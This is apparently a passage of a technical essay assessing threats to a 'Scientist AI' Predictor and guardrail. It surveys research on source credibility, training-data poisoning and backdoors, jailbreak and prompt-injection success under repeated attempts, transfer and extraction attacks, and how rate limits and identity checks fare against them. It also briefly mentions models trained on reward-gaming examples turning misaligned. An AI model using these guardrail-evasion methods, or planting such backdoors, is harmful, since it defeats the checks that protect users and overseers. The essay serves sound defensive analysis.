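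A system could limit the damage by giving less weight to doubtful sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models do this. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was sometimes correct and sometimes too high or too low by a factor of two or three. Across nearly 670,000 trials with 132 sites, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

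The newer and larger models in the test were better at moving toward the truth but no better at judging sources. They included GPT-5 but none of the current leading models, so the result may be out of date. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate a source's reliability before updating, improved its use of outside information.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found clearer preferences between broad types of source. They gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. The subjects were also invented, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more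 followers. An attacker could exploit the preference for popular accounts by buying followers.

When less credible sources repeated a claim, models could reverse these preferences and favour it over the more credible source's claim. The reasoner in the water example makes the same error by counting documents instead of authors. Schuster and colleagues link this effect to findings on disinformation that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published in 2024. They developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. A defence that simply ignored all repetition would discard real agreement between independent sources.

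### How far a warning label helps

The scaffold can attach an explicit warning to a document it retrieves. Bayes' rule specifies how much difference the warning should make. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a source names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. Its choice should then shift the log-odds of the named answer by

log(3r / (1 − r))

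At r = 0.25 the source is guessing, so the shift is zero. At r = 0.95 the shift is about +4.0. At r = 0.05 it is about −1.8, because a report from a source that is nearly always wrong is evidence against whatever it names.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared two small language models, Qwen and Gemma, with this benchmark. It estimated each model's answer probabilities from repeated runs, with and without a hint from a source of stated accuracy. A hint from a 95% accurate source should have multiplied the odds of the named answer by 361 times as much as a hint from a 5% accurate source. The actual ratio was about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models also moved towards the named answer when the stated accuracy was zero.

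The title refers to another test, in which the hint came from the user's dog and the average shift was at least 2. When the prompt described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift fell to about 0.44, which still raises the odds of the suggested answer by about 55%. Guo and colleagues then put hints inside a mock retrieved document. Explicitly warning the model not to trust the document reduced the shift by one or two units but left it well above zero.

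When a professor said that a particular answer was wrong, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. So the models could use negative evidence when somebody stated it outright, but they didn't treat a suggestion from an unreliable source as negative evidence.

Training may partly explain why Qwen and Gemma follow hints. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on artificial questions with one informative source and one useless source, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the useless source too, though less strongly. This doesn't establish the cause in Qwen and Gemma. Those models have two to four billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

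Experiments on AI agents that use search tools support the same conclusion. In one set of results from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents adopted corrupted search results 81.9% of the time when there was no reliability label. The rate was 78.0% with a "low reliability" label and 83.4% with a "high reliability" label. With numerical labels, it was 80.4% for a reliability of 0.10 and 82.8% for 0.95. Every model adopted corrupted results less often with the low label than with the high one, but agents still adopted most of the false information.

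These results bear on contextualization only indirectly. A language model may or may not use a label placed in front of it. The Predictor's training objective would penalise it for departing from the posterior, which should make it give more weight to source information. Whether training achieves this is an empirical question, and the results for language models show that supplying the source is not enough.

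### Documents in the training data

A document planted in the training data can affect every later answer, and developers can't remove its influence by changing the search. Researchers had usually measured such attacks by the share of the data the attacker controls. Larger models looked safer on that measure because they train on more data, so an attacker would need more documents to reach the same share.

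Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In this study, the trigger made the models produce gibberish.

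The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times as many as the attack used.

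They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Clean data don't dilute the attack, probably because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing contradicts its link to gibberish. By contrast, 250 pages that give the wrong capital of France would compete with a vast number of correct ones. I don't expect the 250 figure to carry over to false claims about well-known subjects, but it may be closer to the truth for a little-known company or chemical that nobody else has written about.

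The study also leaves open whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a public assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened slowly when training continued on clean data alone.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can also make an attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

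The longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it vanished when all or none of them were.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with trigger, poison only | Rate with trigger, after adding clean data |
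|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reads other digits as a 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The second experiment used obsolete bird names as the poison, and the third used mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner. The first experiment depends on the model learning from text written by a copy of itself, which is unusual. The other two do not, so the effect is not limited to that situation.

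Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression. Suppose a network predicts a trait, such as speaking German, as a × task + b × trigger, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the poisoned data both are always present along with the trait, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training favours small weights. If it penalises weight on the trigger more heavily, minimising a² + 9b², the solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and the trigger has little effect in a conversation unrelated to lists of numbers. Clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger or the trait, force a to 0, so b must rise to 1 to keep fitting the poisoned examples.

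This is a problem for developers who screen each batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. The 5,000 lists would pass, and the developer's own clean data would then activate the backdoor. An attacker might not need to supply the clean data if the developer already has enough of the same kind. The strongest effect required a close match in task and format, though, and unrelated data alone did not produce the effect.

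The hidden behaviour can be harmful. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming the grading criteria, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Adding ordinary answers under a normal prompt to the training data raised the rate of broadly misaligned replies under the first prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

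Training a model on false facts may also affect more than its answers about those facts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on statements that contradicted what they had already learned, and this could make the models misaligned. The degree of misalignment depended on how the data framed the false answer. One version included instructions to give the answer and never admit that it was false, while another described an alternative world in which it was true. This is a practical problem for developers because a model trained on older data may not be able to tell a real update, such as a new election result, from a falsehood.

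### Whether source labels survive training

Contextualization relies on training that keeps a claim attached to its source. Ordinary language models get little practice at this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers train them on many documents without metadata, so the models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial stylistic features. An attacker can exploit this by copying the style of a reliable source.

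Adding labels to the text may not be enough either. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes experiments in which researchers trained models on false claims accompanied by warnings. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-metre gold medal. The models answered as if the claims were true even when the documents repeated the warnings many times, presented the material as fiction, or attributed it to an unreliable source. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced the average belief rate across six claims to 39.9%.

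This is the most worrying result for contextualization, because the Scientist AI pipeline would store a planted claim in a form similar to "an unreliable website claimed X". But a language model learns to predict the words of a document, including those of a false claim, and that objective doesn't separately require it to judge whether the claim is true. The Predictor would have to estimate the truth of X as its own variable. If that difference explains why language models fail, the Predictor could succeed.

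Some work on labels is more encouraging. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports on models of up to 8 billion parameters trained with each document's web address in front of its text. The addresses mainly helped the models group documents by source, which contextualization needs. The paper didn't test poisoned data, though, and it found that adding a real or invented address to a prompt could steer the model's behaviour, so a label that an outsider can write is another thing to attack. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) also raised the possibility that models can learn during training which sources deserve trust.

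Developers could test contextualization with the water example. They would create sources whose chance of being hostile is known, have one of them make the same claim under ten names, and train a Predictor on the contextualized records. If the Predictor had learned to allow for shared authorship, the ten reports would multiply its odds by about 6.4. A factor in the thousands or millions would mean that it was still treating each report as separate evidence.

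## Attackers who see only inputs and outputs

A black-box attacker can try to get a blocked question past the guardrail, or to find a question that the Predictor gets badly wrong, without knowing how either works. The attacker sends an input, looks at what comes back, changes the input and tries again. The number of queries needed depends heavily on how much each response reveals.

| Feedback | Example | What the attacker learns from a small change to the input |
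|---|---|---|
| Full probability | 0.083112 | Whether the change helped, and by how much |
| Rounded score | 8% | Nothing, unless the change alters the last digit |
| Text answer | "This is unlikely" | Sometimes a shift in wording, which the attacker has to interpret |
| Answered or refused | Refused | Only whether the input has crossed the threshold |

### Why richer feedback saves queries

An attacker who sees full probabilities can measure the effect of a small edit. If the edit moves the probability from 0.0831 to 0.0834, it helped slightly, so the attacker keeps it and looks for another. An attacker who sees only refusals gets the same reply before and after the edit, and so can't tell that it helped.

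Suppose a simple scoring system assigns a weight to each of 100 features. It adds the weights of the features an input contains, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. An attacker who sees exact probabilities can recover the constant and all 100 weights with 101 queries, one for an input with none of the features and one for each feature alone.

For coarser feedback, Kaneko and Baldwin give a lower limit based on Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. To identify one of K equally likely secrets with an error probability of at most ε, an attacker needs at least

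((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries, where I is the number of bits that each response reveals about the secret. If each of the 101 numbers can take 1,024 equally likely values, log₂ K is 1,010. With an error probability of 10%, the attacker needs at least 908 queries when each response reveals one bit, and at least 91 when it reveals ten.

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler limit, log₂(1/ε) / I, which can't hold in every case. A single noiseless bit reveals a yes-or-no secret with no error, yet the number of queries in this formula keeps growing as ε shrinks.

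Real attacks can come close to such limits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) studied attempts to reconstruct a model's hidden scores for possible next words. The counting argument gives a minimum of about 1.5 to 3.6 queries per score, depending on the desired precision, and the best attack needed about one more query per score.

In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, doubling the information in each response roughly halved the number of queries needed by attacks that adjusted each attempt to the previous reply. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries, and extra information made little consistent difference to them.

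### Searching with one bit

An attack can still work when each query reveals only one bit, such as whether the system refused or answered. Suppose the attacker has one input that the system refuses and another that it answers, with a continuous range of inputs between them. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the boundary between refusal and answer. Twenty such tests, each halving the remaining range, locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. Close to the boundary, tiny changes can flip the response, so the attacker can learn about the slope by testing many small random changes and comparing those that flipped the response with those that didn't.

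Researchers have developed this kind of search mainly on image classifiers that return only a label. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli recount in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) that the original attack needed more than 100,000 queries per image on a large standard dataset. Later versions needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. Text is harder to search this way because there is no midpoint between two sentences, though an attacker can still change one word at a time. In February 2026 researchers reported that an automated attack on a deployed language-model safeguard took about 660,000 queries and raised many flags.

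A flagged query may hurt the attacker much more than an unflagged one, because flags can lead to a ban. About half the queries in a standard boundary search are flagged. An attacker can reduce that share by approaching the boundary cautiously from the permitted side, but this takes more queries in total. Salmani and colleagues note that one earlier attack of this type made around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. They weight each kind of query by how much it hurts the attacker, which lowers the weighted total by up to 40% in some settings. If a provider limits only flagged queries, an attacker can still make many unflagged ones, so the query budget in a threat model should state the number of each.

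### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Some attackers don't search at all and simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts may therefore give little protection against someone who can automate them.

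The formula requires every attempt to be a new draw. If a system always gives the same reply to the same input, sending that input 1,000 times counts as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this defect in one of its own tests. Each harmful request had a single disguised wording and the target ran with randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the server grouped its work. The paper recommends that researchers always report what share of the responses were distinct.

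The formula also requires p to be the same for every request. Suppose p is 0.002 for half of an attacker's requests and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts per request the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of the requests, and can never get beyond 50%. When p varies between requests, the success rate is always lower than the formula gives for the average p.

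Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for probabilities. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls as a power law,

C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is small when many requests are almost impossible to break. To predict success at a larger budget, they measure it at n attempts, estimate α, and multiply the unbroken share by (n/N)^α. Using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, they were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a naive baseline.

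According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. A power law through the last two measurements predicts about 79% at 1,000 attempts, so assuming independence makes the model look weaker than it is against an attacker who can make many attempts.

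A public competition in prompt injection shows the same unevenness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the contest's 37 harmful behaviours, and each attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 30 behaviours would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants chose their own targets, so uneven effort explains some of the gap, but some behaviours were probably much harder to produce than others.

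When an attacker learns from earlier attempts, later ones are no longer independent and are more likely to succeed, though the gains can run out quickly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (AI4I security lab, June 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Nearly all confirmed successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model.

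### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

Papers often compare an attack that made five attempts with one that made a hundred. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) reran 11 published attacks with a limit of 100 calls per harmful request, counting every response from the target as one call. The figures for five of these attacks, averaged over five target models, show how differently they use this budget.

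| Attack | How it makes new attempts | Success within 100 calls | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A model rewrites the request and screens the drafts before sending one | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| Best-of-N | Random variations, with no attacking model | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | A model searches through several lines of attack | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | A model revises the request after each reply | 60.8% | 47.8 |
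| AutoDAN | A model evolves a set of prompts | 27.7% | 80.4 |

Which attack ranks as more effective can depend on how many attempts are allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Feng, Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where a method that did worse on the first attempt moved ahead by the fifteenth. A developer who tests a safeguard with five attempts per request may therefore focus on an attack that is less effective than others when more attempts are allowed.

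A limit of five calls to the target would make Best-of-N much less effective but barely affect ReNeLLM, which usually finishes by then. ReNeLLM needs so few because it makes many calls to its own attacking model, and the target's provider can neither see nor limit those calls. He et al. also combined several of the techniques that need fewer resources into a new attack, which succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls and averaged about seven calls to an attacking model.

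The success rates in the table are little evidence about the newest models, because none of the five targets is current. One set of eight fixed templates averaged 90.7% in the same comparison, but the fixed disguises that AI4I tried on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 almost never worked. The rates also depend on what an automated filter, Llama Guard 4, counted as success. The distinction between calls to the target and work done elsewhere is more likely to remain useful than the rates themselves.

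### Moving the search to another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker does the whole search on a surrogate whose internals are open to inspection. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the pure case as one in which the attacker sends the target no queries while building the attack. Limiting queries to the target doesn't slow this search, and the provider sees no burst of failed attempts.

Attacks don't have to transfer reliably to be useful. If each attack has a 5% chance of working on the target, an attacker who tries 20 independent ones has a 64% chance of at least one success. But attacks built on the same surrogate may all fail for the same reason, so the real figure could be much lower.

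Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why attacks transfer between networks in some cases and not others. Two networks can compute the same function but represent their inputs differently inside. Any altered input then has the same effect on both networks' outputs, but an attack that alters one network's internal representation may not work on the other. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first, the transferred attack is as likely to help as to harm, and its typical strength shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, it averages about 1% of the original strength.

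Their experiments fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks that changed the images worked nearly as well on classifiers they had not been built on, while attacks that changed internal layers usually failed on them. In language models, attacks that inserted numbers into the model's internal representation of a prompt mostly failed on other models, even ones with representations of the same size. Text attacks built on two models that also accept images were less predictable, and the success rate of a single attack on other such models ranged from 0 to 100%.

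These results also explain why two teams had found that images designed to break one vision-language model did not work on others, although text attacks often did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image reaches the language part of such a model as a change to its internal representation. Image attacks transferred when the models' representations were closely aligned.

Real surrogates are never identical to their targets, so an attack's success may depend on how similar the two models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 adversarial inputs on 20 open-weight models. They measured similarity by how often two models placed the same harmless prompts close together internally. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked consistently on the source model and if the two models were similar. No very similar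 pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so using an unusual model does not guarantee safety.

The strength of the surrogate's own defences matters too. After the prompt-injection competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models.

| Origin of the attacks | Result on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model (44 attacks) | 44–81% succeeded on every other model |
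| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% succeeded |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models | 25–64% succeeded on other vulnerable models, 1% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5 |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* suggests that attacks that work on well-defended models exploit weaknesses most models share, while simpler attacks are enough to break less well-defended ones. Some of this transfer between models may be an artefact, because participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next before the organisers reran the attacks. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally broken. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the same pattern in an earlier competition and warns that different AI systems could fail together.

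This means a poorly defended open model is a bad place to prepare an attack on a well-defended target. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak methods, found that even the method that transferred best succeeded only about 43% of the time on average, and the targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Several methods worked better on the target than on the source, which can happen when the target is less protected than the source.

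### Spending queries on a better surrogate

An attacker without a good surrogate can make one by copying the target. In model extraction, the attacker sends the target many inputs, collects the responses and trains a model to imitate them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to work on prediction services and credits Papernot and colleagues with using a copied image classifier to build transferable attacks in 2017. Extraction uses up queries, but they can all be harmless, and the attacker can then search for an attack on the copy without limit.

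Angell and colleagues tested this link by training a surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions. To preserve the surrogate's safety training, they added refusals it had written itself. They never sent the target a harmful request, so a filter for dangerous questions would have detected nothing during the copying. In one of three model pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, with most of the increase early in training. In all three pairs, jailbreaks transferred better after training, including new ones built on the trained surrogate.

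The experiment used small open models without the separate filters that commercial services place around a model. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because safeguards trained into a model's weights are exposed to this kind of copying. A copy of the model doesn't include the filter, so an attacker would still have to get past it.

More queries do not always make a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the text answers of a 70-billion-parameter target. It measured the copy's capability (accuracy on standard tests) separately from its fidelity (how closely its replies resembled the target's). With 1,000 queries, one attack reached 61.1% accuracy, almost the best result, but a fidelity of only 0.07 out of 1. Another had the highest fidelity,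 0.35, with 59.1% accuracy.

Someone who wants a cheap replacement for the target needs a capable copy, but a transfer attacker probably needs fidelity more, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues tested four attacks at several query budgets, and raising the budget to 10,000 queries sharply reduced fidelity for two of them. They didn't run transfer attacks from their copies, so the benchmark doesn't show how much fidelity such an attack needs.

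The defences did no better than the attacks at giving consistent results:

- Changing the target's answers to make them worse training material reduced the success of some extraction methods but had little effect on others.
- Hidden signals in the answers, meant to show up later in any copy, often left no detectable trace.
- Detectors that inspect queries recognised an attack that generated its own distinctive questions, but largely missed one that drew ordinary questions from a fixed collection.
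- A test for whether one model derives from another did not reliably separate copies from unrelated models.

An attacker can also rewrite the target's answers before training on them. Rewriting them weakened one kind of hidden signal, but it made the copies less faithful and usually less capable.

A defence can also look strong because its designers assumed a weak attacker. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose that every evaluation specify a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The data budget is the number of different questions the attacker has. The interface profile lists what the service accepts, how it processes the answer and what it returns.

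They applied this to antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's choice of words to make its answers harmful to train on. The original evaluation used 5,231 mathematics problems and let the attacker ask each one once. In the range where the target remained useful, the defence cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the target's own accuracy by 20%. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy without more queries. Doubling the number of queries allowed recovered nearly all of it at the three weakest of five settings. If the interface also let the attacker choose the first word of each answer, allowing more queries recovered nearly all of it at every setting.

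Libon and colleagues argue that an evaluation should allow the attacker at least as many queries as an honest user needs to get a correct answer. If a defence makes the target answer incorrectly half the time, an honest user who can recognise a wrong answer will need two queries on average. Under this rule, a defence that degrades answers more has to withstand more queries.

### What carries over to calibrated probabilities

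No published experiment has tested black-box attacks on a Scientist AI Predictor, so everything in this section is inference. The most direct concern is the probabilities a Predictor returns. Libon and colleagues report that many language-model providers have restricted access to word probabilities because they make extraction easier. A Predictor's developers can't remove its probabilities, because its purpose is to return them.

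One defense is to round the reported probabilities. Rounding 8.31% to 8% matters little to most users, but a user comparing risks of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 would see 0% for both, so the steps would have to be finer for small probabilities. Rounding also makes the one-bit search take more queries but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can begin with an input whose probability lies at the edge between two rounded values, where a tiny change alters the reported number.

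The guardrail directly reveals much less, since its two harm estimates stay hidden and the user sees only whether it withheld the answer. But these estimates are answers to questions about probability, so a user who asked how likely harm H would be if the system released a certain answer might get a number close to the guardrail's own estimate. With a full probability instead of one bit of feedback, the user could find wordings just below the threshold much more easily. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the exact definition of H and the guardrail's context secret, or by withholding answers to questions that closely resemble the guardrail's own.

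Repeating a query exactly should be useless when the Predictor answers in a single pass, because a fixed network gives the same number each time, so the attacker would have to vary the wording. If one wording in 100,000 got a dangerous question past the guardrail, an attacker who tried 100,000 independent wordings would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But wordings with the same meaning are unlikely to be independent, and the more consistently the Predictor treats them, the fewer different attempts the attacker has. Consistency would therefore be worth measuring as a security property as well as a sign of accuracy.

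Consistency also makes the Predictor easier to copy. If its probabilities obey the usual rules, an attacker who knows the probability of A, and of B given A, can multiply them to get the probability that both are true. The attacker could then train a surrogate on answers to questions it never asked, as well as on the answers it received.

Better training may change which attacks transfer. Attacks that exploit errors specific to one network, as those on small inference networks seemed to, should transfer poorly and become rarer as training improves. But two well-trained Predictors with the same prior and data should compute nearly the same function, because both approach the same posterior. An input that misleads one by shifting the exact posterior will then mislead the other too, by the argument of Gupta and colleagues. Running the guardrail on a second Predictor trained on the same data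 would therefore protect against errors specific to the first, but not against an attack on the posterior they share.

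## Access restrictions, identity checks and rate limits

A provider can limit how many questions each user asks, which users get the most capable version of the system, how much each answer reveals and who may add to the evidence. Most of these limits apply to accounts, and an attacker can open more than one, so their effectiveness depends on how well the provider can identify the person behind each account.

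### The price of a new identity

Suppose an attacker needs 600,000 queries, a little fewer than the automated attack of February 2026 took, and the service allows 1,000 per account per day. With one account the attack takes 600 days, and with 600 accounts it takes one day. The attacker can trade accounts against time in any proportion, as long as

accounts × days × daily limit per account ≥ queries needed

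The protection from the limit therefore depends mostly on the price of a new identity. At $2 per account, the accounts for the one-day attack cost $1,200. If identity checks raise the price to $200, they cost $120,000. If the service also bans an account after 50 flagged queries, and half of the attacker's queries are flagged, each account lasts for only 100 queries. The attacker then needs 6,000 accounts, which cost $1.2 million at the higher price.

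The same limit has very different effects on the attacks measured so far:

| Attack | Queries to the target | Time with one account at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search against a deployed safeguard | 660,000 | 660 days |
| Training a surrogate on the target's answers | 52,000 | 52 days |
| Trying 20 attacks built on a surrogate | 20 | Less than a day |
| Splitting one forbidden question into permitted ones | 12 | Less than a day |
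| Planting 250 documents in the training data | 0 | The limit doesn't apply |

Rate limits work against searches that learn from the target's responses. They don't limit the search in a transfer attack, which runs on the attacker's own computers, so Libon and colleagues don't count this local work toward an attacker's budget. A limit low enough to prevent twenty queries would also stop a doctor who has many questions about a complicated patient. Someone who poisons the evidence needs no account, except perhaps to check whether the answer has changed.

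The provider could instead set one limit for all users combined, for example by answering at most 5,000 questions a day about a certain toxin. Extra accounts wouldn't raise the total. But if honest users send 4,000 questions a day, an attacker sends 46,000, and the service chooses at random which to answer, honest users get only 400 answers a day. The attacker still collects 600,000 answers in about four and a half months. Applying a combined limit only to accounts that share a payment card or a network address would spare most honest users, but the provider would need evidence linking the accounts.

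### Sixteen million exchanges

A well-funded group can easily open many accounts, which weakens per-account rate limits. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the answers. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account in total, so the average account could have sent them all in one day without reaching a limit of 1,000 a day. Some accounts were used much more heavily. Moonshot sent 3.4 million of the exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

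Much of the access came through commercial proxy services that resell Claude. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through metadata and patterns across accounts rather than the wording of single requests. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around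 its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

These campaigns aimed to copy capabilities, but an attacker could have used the same accounts to look for a way past a guardrail. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had most often used. Attackers will use the easiest route, so strict checks on ordinary customers achieve little if a student account needs only an email address.

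### When the service cannot link the accounts

An attacker with many accounts can divide one harmful task among them. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work out how well any defence can do against this. They distinguish a linkable group, a set of requests that the service can tell belong together, from an access coalition, a party that can combine all the answers it receives. An attacker with 600 unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over 600 linkable groups, while a proxy service's account may be one linkable group that serves many coalitions.

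The service can observe the groups but not the coalitions. If three new accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful program, they may belong to three programmers or to one attacker, and the requests look identical either way. Sun and colleagues prove that the service cannot tell the two cases apart using anything it computes from those requests, including draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal activations.

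The defender can still make the attack fail by refusing one of the pieces, but this means refusing honest users too. Suppose a task needs three pieces, and during the attack honest users send 10 requests for the first piece, 40 for the second and 100 for the third. Refusing everyone the first piece stops the attack with the fewest honest requests refused, 10. A defender who can't tell the attacker's request from those 10, and refuses it with probability 0.5, will also refuse 5 honest requests on average.

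Let D be this cheapest cost, added up over all the tasks that the provider wants to prevent. Let B be the average number of honest requests for the same pieces that the defender blocks during one attack. If the attacker makes a single attempt at each piece, then

attack success ≥ 1 − B / D

where success is measured on the task that the attacker is most likely to complete. An ideal defender can reach this limit with one biased coin toss per attack, which decides whether to refuse the cheapest piece of every task or to refuse nothing. In the example, D is 10. A defender who may block only 1% of the 150 honest requests has B = 1.5, so the attack succeeds at least 85% of the time.

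If only one honest person had wanted the first piece, D would have been 1, and almost the same budget would have stopped every attack. A provider can therefore prevent a task with a small budget if the task needs at least one piece that hardly anyone else asks for. Tasks made entirely of popular pieces are much harder to prevent.

The formula assumes that honest and attacking requests arrive through similar accounts. Suppose instead that all 10 honest requests for the first piece come from one laboratory's account. The defender can refuse the first request for that piece from any account and allow later ones. The laboratory then loses one request, or 0.7% of the honest total, while an attacker who uses a new account and asks once gets nothing. On the data Sun and colleagues collected, an ideal defender could stop every attack by blocking 0.80% of honest requests when honest users had such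 stable accounts, but had to block 17.54% when each honest user arrived through a new account.

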